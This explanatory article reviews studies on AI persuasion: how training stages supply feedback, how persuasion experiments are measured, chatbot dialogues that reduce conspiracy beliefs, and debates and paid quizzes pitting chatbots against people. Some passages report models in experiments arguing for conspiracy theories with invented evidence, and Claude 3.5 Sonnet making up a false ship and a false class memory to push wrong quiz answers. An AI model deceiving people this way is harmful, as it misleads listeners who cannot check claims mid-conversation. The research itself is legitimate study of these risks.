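# Can language models learn persuasion and social skill from text, without practice on people?

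## The question, and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. In recent years, researchers have run controlled experiments in which chatbots try to change people's minds in written conversation, and the chatbots have often done as well as human persuaders or better. Most of them had no known training aimed at persuasion. They were trained on enormous amounts of text and given some general training in how to answer users. People disagree about whether that is enough to teach persuasion, and whether it would be enough to teach other social skills.

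Sceptics argue from how people learn. Someone who reads a great deal about others may come to predict what they believe, want and will probably do, but learning to persuade them seems to require trying it on people and finding out whether it worked. A developer could hire people for a model to practise on, which is slow and expensive, or have it practise on other models playing people, which is cheap but useful only if those models react as people do. Training also lacks an automatic score. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nothing comparable checks whether an argument would have changed someone's mind. If all this is right, even very advanced systems should stay socially clumsy for a long time.

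Reed (2026) makes the general version of this case in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise. For most tasks, he argues, the written record contains descriptions, commentary and advice but not the steps of the task, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Software is his main exception, because the work itself is text. He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because the preferences of customers or voters do not exist as data until somebody deals with them, and a system that improved itself against its own internal tests would mostly get better at those tests. Reed is writing about the automation of AI research, and he calls part of his case a guess, but his examples include negotiating and winning office.

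The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that knowledge about people and societies will often require experiments on people, which societies will not let developers scale up quickly. They contrast a program that taught itself chess in hours, by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning happened on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for the data to come in and how people may not want to be experimented on.

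There is some evidence that artificial listeners are also poor stand-ins for real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found that models playing customers were more cooperative and less easily frustrated than real people given the same task. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had models play people who had posted on Reddit, and found that the models agreed only slightly with the real posters about which replies had changed the posters' minds.

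Language models can already persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose commercial chatbots moved opinion further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Whether this shows that models can learn persuasion without practice on people depends on what counts as "learned from text" and on what the experimenters measured.

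### What each stage of training supplies

A new salesperson could learn by reading transcripts of other people's calls, by rehearsing with a colleague who plays the customer, or by calling real customers. A language model can likewise learn from records of what others did, from simulated practice, or from practice on people. The stages of its training provide very different amounts of each.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next piece of text throughout a huge body of writing, and training adjusts its internal numbers after each prediction to make the next one a little better. Anything it learns about people at this stage comes from written records such as forum arguments, novels, speeches, sales manuals and advice columns. There are good theoretical arguments on both sides of whether a model that can continue a written argument can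 also argue.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The training that follows, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. One common step is chat tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, so it is still learning only from records. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chat-tuned a range of openly available models on the same 100,000 general conversations, none of them chosen for persuasiveness.

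Developers of commercial chatbots then usually add learning from human ratings. People compare several replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, a reward model, to predict those verdicts, and uses its scores for reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely. So the flat statement that chatbots get no feedback from people is false. The model tries something, a person reacts, and the reaction changes the model. But the person has answered the question "which reply is better?", and nobody has asked whether they now believe something they did not believe before. A model can learn from such verdicts to be clear, polite and confident, and to sound well informed. Any of these might help it persuade, and that makes ratings an awkward middle case. (Some developers have another model do the rating, which turns this step into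 a simulation.)

Training models on persuasion outcomes goes a step further and is unusual. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in two ways, using conversations whose effect on the listener they had measured. They trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send.

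A model can also receive lessons from earlier trials through its prompt, the written instruction it gets before a conversation begins, without any change to its internal numbers. The 2025 experiments compared eight prompts, including instructions to be as persuasive as possible, to tell stories, and to hear out the listener's views before arguing, which is known as deep canvassing. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, and the AI received it in the 2026 contests. The chatbots that beat the debaters were therefore using a lesson from experiments on almost 77,000 people, though a small one. Picking one option out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, and someone might have guessed the right option without any experiment.

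These cases give the term "interactive trial" its edges. An interactive trial is an attempt on a real or simulated listener whose outcome comes back to improve the persuader. A conversation from which nobody learns is not one. Rated replies are trials at pleasing a reader, and they become trials at persuasion only if the rating depends on a changed mind. "Without interactive trials" can accordingly mean several things:

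- No reaction from any person at any stage. Pretrained models, and chat-tuned models that only copied text, can meet this standard; chatbots that learned from ratings cannot.
- No feedback on persuasion outcomes in training. The chat-tuned models of the 2025 experiments meet this standard, because the researchers did the tuning themselves and could see what went in. Commercial chatbots may meet it, but outsiders cannot check.
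- No feedback on persuasion outcomes in training or in the choice of prompt. The AI in the 2026 contests fails this one.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the post-training done by developers of commercial chatbots as opaque. These developers also hold vast numbers of conversations in which users express opinions, and some end with the user conceding the point. A company could learn from those concessions without running an experiment, but the public can't see whether any company does.

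### How a persuasion experiment works

The 2025 experiments used a typical design. British adults recruited online passed a short writing test, learned that they might talk to an AI, and received a random political issue. They rated how much they agreed with a position on that issue, using three scales from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. A computer then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a model instructed to argue for the position, a written message, or a control group with no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted two to ten turns. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

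The persuasive effect is the persuaded group's average opinion afterwards minus the control group's, in percentage points of the scale. In an invented example, 400 people, 100 in each group, give their view on closing a town centre to private cars.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat (control) | 50 | 52 | – |
| Written message | 50 | 58 | 6 |
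| Human persuader | 50 | 59 | 7 |
| AI persuader | 50 | 63 | 11 |

The AI's listeners moved by 13 points on average, but the control group moved by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it. The AI's effect was therefore 11 points, and the human's was 7. The difference is 4 points on a 100-point scale, though a newspaper could truthfully report that the AI was 57 per cent more persuasive. The 11 points are an average change, not the percentage of listeners who changed sides. Everyone may have shifted by 11 points, or a fifth of them by 55 and the rest not at all.

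Smaller gaps need larger samples to detect. Suppose that opinions within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 1.96 × 20 × √(2/100), or about 5.5 points. The AI's 11-point lead over the control group is then clearly real, but its 4-point lead over the human could be luck. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 1.8 points, so the 4-point lead is unlikely to be luck. Studies that compare human and AI persuaders therefore need thousands of conversations.

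Researchers usually refine the subtraction by adjusting for each person's opinion at the start, because random assignment makes the groups alike only on average. The statistical model that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted in their 2026 contests also adjusts for the issue, how many of these conversations the listener has already had, and differences between individual listeners and between individual persuaders. Adjusting for persuaders matters most in the human groups, because twenty conversations by one gifted debater are weaker evidence about debaters in general than one conversation each by twenty debaters.

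Dropouts can bias these measurements. If the listeners whom a persuader annoys leave before the second rating, the ratings of those who remain will overstate its effect. In the 2026 contests, between 3.5 and 5 per cent of matched listeners left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups. The AI still led when the researchers recalculated the gap under pessimistic assumptions about the missing listeners. A harder problem is that people who have just heard an argument may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and answer accordingly. Asking the same people again weeks or months later helps, since the urge to please should have faded by then, and it also shows how much of the change lasted.

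### Better than what?

The table's last row supports three findings, each relevant to a different question: 11 points compared with no argument, 5 compared with a written message and 4 compared with a human persuader.

A difference from a control group shows that the conversation had an effect, though a leaflet might have had as large an effect. Results from studies with different controls are also not exactly comparable. In the 2026 contests, the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, which subtracts any effect that a friendly exchange with a chatbot has on people's answers.

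Comparing conversation with a written message comes closer to measuring social skill, because a message cannot adapt when the reader objects or loses interest. In 2025 the researchers had some participants read a 200-word text and others talk to the same kind of model that wrote it. The conversations were more persuasive, but they lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more material than the text. Some of the gain may come from responsiveness and some from the amount of material, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

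How well an AI does against human persuaders depends on who they are and the conditions they work under. In the 2026 contests, they ranged from online workers paid £12 an hour with no preparation to debaters with three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash prizes. Everyone typed, and listeners did not know whether they were talking to a human or the AI. The humans took about a minute and a half to write each reply, and the AI took less than a second. The AI lost its lead when it was limited to human speed and length, which suggests that the contest measured speed and volume of writing at least as much as tact. That hardly matters to a campaign manager choosing whom to employ, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether the model has learned to handle people.

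Persuasion tests also differ in what the listener stands to lose. A survey respondent loses nothing by moving a slider, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to tests of this kind. Their forecast, which is narrower than critics sometimes allow, is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A published reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts their predictions about persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be. Whatever survey opinions show about persuasion in the ordinary sense, they cannot falsify this forecast, because they don't measure whether people act against their self-interest.

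### Three claims

The dispute runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that models persuade strangers well. Randomised experiments can test this directly, and most of the published evidence comes from them. The participants are mostly paid volunteers who agreed to a written conversation with a stranger, usually only once.

Another claim is that models can persuade people without having trained on persuasion outcomes. Even a large effect on listeners cannot establish this, because we also need to know how the model was trained. Chat-tuned open models therefore provide better evidence here than stronger commercial ones. This claim could be false even if the first is true, if the effect came mostly from the choice of prompt or from undisclosed training.

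The broadest claim is that models can learn social skill in general from text without practice on people, including how to bargain, keep up a relationship over months, and win the trust of someone who has reason to be wary. Confirming the first two claims would not establish this one. If models win arguments chiefly by producing many relevant facts very fast, their persuasiveness depends little on social skill, and a sceptic could accept every result in the persuasion experiments and still expect the same models to negotiate badly.

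## Dialogues with people who believe conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reports that about eight minutes of conversation with a chatbot lowered belief by about 20 per cent among 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Psychologists had long treated conspiracy theories as the standard example of a belief that evidence does not change. The finding challenges an influential view that people hold these theories because they meet a need, such as a need for certainty or control, and so have a motive to ignore counterevidence.

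The three psychologists suspected that earlier attempts had failed because most debunking is generic. People may believe the same theory for quite different reasons, and a leaflet can cover only some of them. A language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose that a participant thinks explosives, and not the hijacked aircraft, brought down the World Trade Center in 2001.

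1. The participant describes the theory in their own words and, on the next page, the evidence that convinced them. This one writes that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, condenses the answer into one sentence. The participant rates that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who gave it at least 50.
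3. A program inserts the participant's theory, reasons and rating into the model's instructions, which also tell it to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the belief. The participant's own account serves as the opening message, so the model's first reply can already answer it.
4. The model replies. The three authors describe the jet-fuel case in an article for MIT Technology Review, which a Slovenian magazine reprinted (*Kako razbiti teorije zarote*). The chatbot agrees that jet fuel cannot melt steel. It then adds that, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction, the fuel burns hot enough to cut the steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower.
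5. The participant answers, and the exchange continues for three rounds. Each time, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far. The model could not search the web, and its replies often ran to hundreds of words.
6. The participant rates the same sentence again.

All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The control group, 40 per cent of them, had a conversation in the same format about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better.

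In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, give or take about 3 points. In the second, which had more participants and slightly different questions, the effect was 12.3 points. The 20 per cent figure in the headlines is the fall relative to people's initial belief. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the treatment group changed sides, ending below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

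Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment to rate their theory again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return of belief. The result held when they assumed that everyone who had dropped out had gone back to their original view. The conversations also slightly reduced belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. In the second experiment, people became more willing to unfollow accounts that spread their theory and to argue with others who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of it did not clearly fall, but few had wanted to join one in the first place.

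A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a selection of conversations covering the 11 main types of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. This is reassuring, but it covers only a handful of conversations. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind control experiments. Their belief did not fall, although there were too few of them to estimate the effect precisely.

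### The correction

By late June 2026, Science had issued an expression of concern about the 2024 article, which is a warning to readers and not a retraction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers had sent Science a corrected analysis with slightly different numbers, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal was evaluating it. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Those experiments matter more than the reanalysis because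 errors in the original dataset cannot affect them.

On 29 September 2026, the authors added a correction archive to their data deposit in Dryad, a public repository. The corrected main analyses include 2,044 believers, about 7 per cent fewer than the original 2,190. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20 per cent, that the effect lasted two months, and that it spilled over to other beliefs. The results on protest intentions now use only part of the second experiment. The authors have also prepared replacement supplementary materials, so a formal correction is presumably close, but it is unclear whether Science had published one by early October 2026. The figures above are from the original article.

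### Evidence or rapport

A patient listener who takes someone's worries seriously may change that person's mind without relying much on facts. If the chatbot had worked this way, the 2024 result would be good evidence of social skill. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by running eight versions of the dialogue, each differing from the original in one respect. The experiment had 1,297 participants according to the 2025 version of the paper and 1,290 according to the 2026 version.

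| Version | What the researchers changed | Participants | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: a close copy of the 2024 dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Told the model to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the model to be as brief as possible while still persuading | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
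| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted summary | Left the participant's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief first | Asked for the rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the baseline. The other differences are small enough to be chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. So it shows that none of the other features is essential, though some of them may still contribute.

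When the model could not use evidence, it still told people that their theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and feelings. It acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked believers to think of people the events had hurt, such as the first responders of 9/11. These conversations contained on average 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The model built as much rapport as in the baseline, but this didn't help much.

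There is stronger evidence that rapport mattered little. When the researchers told the model to inform people or to be brief, it kept its factual rebuttals and dropped most of the friendly material, and belief fell just as far. Across conversations, belief fell further when the model's first message contained more evidence or cited more sources, but the amount of rapport was unrelated to the change. This comparison is only a correlation, and it relies on scores given by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Participants who had changed their minds mostly credited tailored facts and logic.

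A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether reducing belief requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message written in reply to the participant's account, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 per cent, so going back and forth may help a bit.

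These dialogues may work because people defer to a machine they regard as neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leading some participants to believe they were talking to a human expert, and belief in the conspiracy theories fell by a similar amount. The effect was larger among people who trust AI more, but it was still more than 10 points among those who trust it little.

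The chatbot therefore seems to persuade mostly by knowing a great deal and choosing the facts that answer a particular person's argument. This ability is narrower than social skill, though it does require understanding the argument. Relevance seems to matter more than quantity in this setting, because halving the length of the replies cut the number of claims by a third without weakening the effect. Studies of political persuasion give more weight to the number of claims. The kind of rapport a chatbot builds in a few messages to a stranger added little to the effect of the facts, but this doesn't show that rapport cannot change minds.

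### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all these experiments, the model argued for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs this advantage to persuade people in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They first released the preprint in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about (rated between 25 and 75). Each then talked with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

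One participant had heard that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the theory at 49. GPT-4o, with its normal safeguards, endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it. The participant went from mild concern to writing that people needed to stand up to those in power, and then rated the theory at 99. The model then rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, as it did for everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. The participant's final rating was 10.

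That is an extreme case. The averages, in points on the same scale, were as follows.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers let the models invent evidence, except where they required accuracy. They included no control group without persuasion because beliefs in earlier control groups had hardly changed. The newer models' larger effects may be partly due to length, since these models wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o did.

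The models were about as good at raising belief in conspiracies as at lowering it. Another AI system with web access checked the claims the models made for conspiracies. It rated 23 per cent of standard GPT-4o's claims as false, compared with 41 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's and over 80 per cent of Grok 4's and Gemini 3 Pro's. In the GPT-4o experiments that allowed the model to invent claims, listeners still rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues conclude that people respond to things that look like facts because they can't check them mid-conversation.

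Arguments against conspiracy theories did have some advantages over arguments for them. With the first GPT-4o model, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The correcting conversation left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a conspiracy cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with any model.

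Telling GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracies by about two-thirds. In 15 per cent of the conversations with this instruction, it didn't really argue for the theory, and often drifted into arguing against it. In the rest, it still raised belief somewhat by selecting true facts and omitting context. GPT-5.2 mostly disobeyed the instruction to promote a conspiracy, even when it was allowed to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of these conversations, so belief fell by 14 points.

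These results make it harder to attribute the 2024 finding to the strength of the evidence alone. A model that invents evidence has to write something a listener will find credible, which looks more like a general ability to argue. But believers have written a great deal in support of their theories, so the models also had plenty of text to imitate when arguing for them.

### Beliefs tied to prejudice

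Classic conspiracy theories about moon landings and aliens may be easy to talk people out of, because few people build their identity on them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried a harder case in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk their belief, and others talked to it about working from home. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

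Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the neutral chat, and by 9.3 points more than after the bare warning. The dialogue raised favourability towards Jews by 7 points among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable, but did not change it among participants overall. It worked less well on those who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories.

The effect also faded more than in 2024. When Rabb and colleagues asked again after about five weeks, they estimated that 49 per cent of the original effect remained. Belief in the treatment group, which had fallen from 82 to 67, had risen only to 70, but belief in the control group had drifted down, which narrowed the gap. The two months of undiminished effect found in 2024 may therefore be at the optimistic end of the range.

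Another approach avoids supplying facts. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, describes a chatbot that prompts believers to reflect on what is uncertain in their theory. They were less convinced afterwards. This seems at odds with the view that only counterevidence works, although no experiment has compared this kind of chatbot with one that supplies facts.

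### What the model already had

GPT-4 Turbo could not have practiced on the participants in the 2024 study beforehand, and it learned nothing from them during the study. Each conversation started afresh, and no ratings went back to the model. The researchers wrote its instructions, which were simple. But OpenAI's post-training is as opaque here as it is for other commercial chatbots.

The model also could not have prepared for each person's exact mixture of reasons. People who believe the same conspiracy theory defend it very differently. One of the antisemitic theories was the Great Replacement, the claim that a hidden elite is deliberately replacing white populations. Of the claims participants made in support of it, 60 per cent came from only one person each.

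Rand told New Atlas, in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, that there is a lot of debunking information about the classic theories and that the model is good at pulling it together. Books, official reports and forum arguments have covered the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings for decades. For a well-known theory, the model needed to recognise which known objection a participant was raising and explain the known answer clearly.

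Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested how far the method depends on such a stock of answers by trying it on events that had only just happened. One experiment ran in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas, 1,514 adults with conspiratorial beliefs about these events talked to a version of Google's Gemini, read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, or chatted about cats and dogs. The chatbot lowered these beliefs too. Pretraining cannot have included events that were days old, so any specific information the model had about them came from its instructions, a search or the participants. It could still draw on general ways of reasoning about such claims, and it said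 when there was too little information to reach a conclusion.

The model also had less to do than a persuader normally would. Someone who argues with a relative over dinner has to find out what the relative thinks without starting a quarrel, and has to keep them in the conversation. In the experiments, participants wrote out their theory and their reasons before the model's first message, and the researchers paid them to finish.

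### Objections

People who answer surveys for money may be unusually open to persuasion. Costello and colleagues reply that participants signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out. In the 2024 study, the dialogues also worked on a sample from a different supplier, whose respondents tend to be less attentive. The dialogues worked on people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, but reduced their belief by only about 6 points. Costello and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that the dialogues work on people active in conspiracy groups. Outside an experiment, a believer would first have to choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

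Participants may also have answered to please the researchers. The best evidence against this comes from the group that read only a warning. The warning made the researchers' view of the belief very plain, yet belief in that group fell by only about 4 points more than in the control group. The two-month follow-up is also evidence against it. Neither rules it out, because someone who has just received a long, courteous reply may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read a single sentence.

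Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first 2024 experiment, nearly three-quarters of the treatment group stayed at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. The defenders can point out that earlier attempts did much worse, with an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations in a review that the 2024 article cites, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the article's two experiments. The comparison is rough because many of the earlier studies tried to prevent belief or tested arguments on people who did not hold the theory.

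The main limitation of these experiments for comparing AI with people is that none included a human persuader. The test of whether people defer to machines changed only whom participants thought they were talking to, and an AI wrote all the replies. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. A historian of the Kennedy assassination, given the same 1,200 words, might match the chatbot on that subject but would probably struggle with a participant who wanted to discuss chemtrails.

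## Debates and paid contests against ordinary people

To test whether people could persuade as well as a chatbot, two teams gave online workers and chatbots the same task. One team arranged debates on political and social questions, and the other ran a quiz in which persuaders could win money.

### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, matched 900 Americans with an opponent for a typed debate. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, the model that preceded the one in the 2024 conspiracy study. A debate went like this:

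1. The participant filled in a form about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.
2. The platform drew one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The participant rated their agreement from 1 to 5.
3. The platform assigned them a side at random, whatever they believed.
4. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, while the opponent argued the other side.
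5. They rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

In half of the debates, the opponent could also see the participant's form. GPT-4 had instructions to use these details to choose arguments that would convince this particular person. Human opponents who saw the form got no extra time to think about it.

Unlike in the usual persuasion experiment, each listener in this experiment was also arguing for the opposite side. There was no control group that skipped the debate, so the results only show how the kinds of opponent compare with one another.

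### What 81.2 and 64.4 per cent mean

The researchers first reversed the ratings where needed so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's side. For example, someone assigned to argue for uniforms who rated the idea 2 out of 5 got a score of 6 − 2 = 4.

The statistical model uses the odds that a listener's final score *Y* is above each cut-off *a* from 1 to 4. These odds are the chance that the score is above the cut-off divided by the chance that it isn't, or P(*Y* > *a*) / P(*Y* ≤ *a*). The model adjusts for the listener's rating before the debate and estimates how much each kind of opponent multiplies these odds, compared with a human opponent who had not seen the form.

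For GPT-4 with the form, the factor was 1.812, hence the 81.2 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.26 to 2.61. If 40 out of 100 people who debate a human end up leaning towards their opponent's side, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, or 55 people out of 100. If the human had won over only 10 people, GPT-4 would win over 17. So the figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 per cent more people or moved them 81 per cent further. In a simpler analysis that treats the ratings as ordinary numbers, GPT-4's lead was 0.36 points, or 9 per cent of the scale's range.

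The 64.4 per cent is the same result expressed as a probability, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It describes pairs made up of one person who debated GPT-4 with the form and one who debated a human without it, leaving out pairs whose opponents were equally persuasive. GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 per cent of the remaining pairs, with a margin of error from about 56 to 72, where chance would give 50. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and if 40 per cent of pairs were tied, GPT-4 would come out ahead in 39 per cent of all pairs and behind in 21 per cent. People often fail to mention that ties are excluded. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 article about medical information, repeats the 64.4 per cent as if it covered every comparison.

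### GPT-4 without the form

The 81.2 per cent figure reflects two differences between the opponents, because GPT-4 had personal details and the humans did not. When neither had them, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher with GPT-4, but the margin of error runs from 16.2 per cent lower to 77.3 per cent higher. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The experiment was probably too small to tell whether GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive, since only 150 people debated GPT-4 without personal details, though Salvi and colleagues describe the two as on a par.

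The article originally claimed that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. After correction, GPT-4 with the form had a 48.7 per cent advantage in the odds over GPT-4 without it, but the margin runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the difference could be chance. Human opponents who saw the form did slightly worse than those who didn't, though that could also be chance. In their much larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information had only a small effect on average.

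GPT-4 won with shorter texts than the humans wrote. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. Its arguments were more analytical and harder to read, while people told more stories and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Participants who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's side, perhaps because losing to a machine is less embarrassing or because they took good arguments as a sign that their opponent was an AI.

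Listeners tended to end up closer to the side they had been told to argue, except in debates against GPT-4 with the form. Writing in favour of a position can make people believe it more, so some of GPT-4's lead may come from counteracting this effect better than the humans did. That is still an achievement, but a different one from persuading someone who only reads.

### A quiz with a prize for persuading

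Participants in these debates had nothing to gain from being right or from persuading anyone. A second team paid people for both and published its first results in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The team has since revised the paper under a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

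In the experiment, 888 American participants took a quiz and another 354 acted as persuaders. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a "Shiamesh" civilisation. Others asked for a forecast two weeks ahead, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question for two to three minutes with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

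For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Persuaders knew the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might not help.

Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most successful persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner, and the 25 most accurate without one each got another £10.

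| Quiz taker's partner | Persuader's goal | Took the persuader's side (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2 |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1 | 78.0 |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7 | 55.1 |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4 | 62.4 |

Quiz takers sided with Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 per cent of the time, a lead of 7.6 points. The lead was 3.5 points when persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 when they argued for the wrong one. One reason is that quiz takers already knew many of the right answers, such as that Neil Armstrong, not "Lassie Armstrong", was the first person on the moon, which left less room for improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed the 12 questions that more than 90 per cent of people got right on their own, Claude's lead on right answers fell to 2.7 points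 and could have been due to chance. Its lead on wrong answers hardly changed.

In the chats, both Claude and human persuaders made up details to support wrong answers. One question asked whether Darwin had sailed on the Beagle. Claude told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour, that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, and that it remembered this from a history of science class. A human persuader told another that the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

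Liu and colleagues say that persuasion also affected quiz takers' earnings, but they give no separate figure for this. The number of prizes was fixed, so persuasion could change who won but not the total that quiz takers received. Each quiz taker also got both honest and dishonest advice, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Averaged across the two kinds of advice, accuracy was about 69 per cent for Claude's partners and 70 per cent for the humans' partners, the same as for people working alone or very slightly worse. Only a persuader who consistently misled people would have done them much harm.

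#### Why the lead shrank

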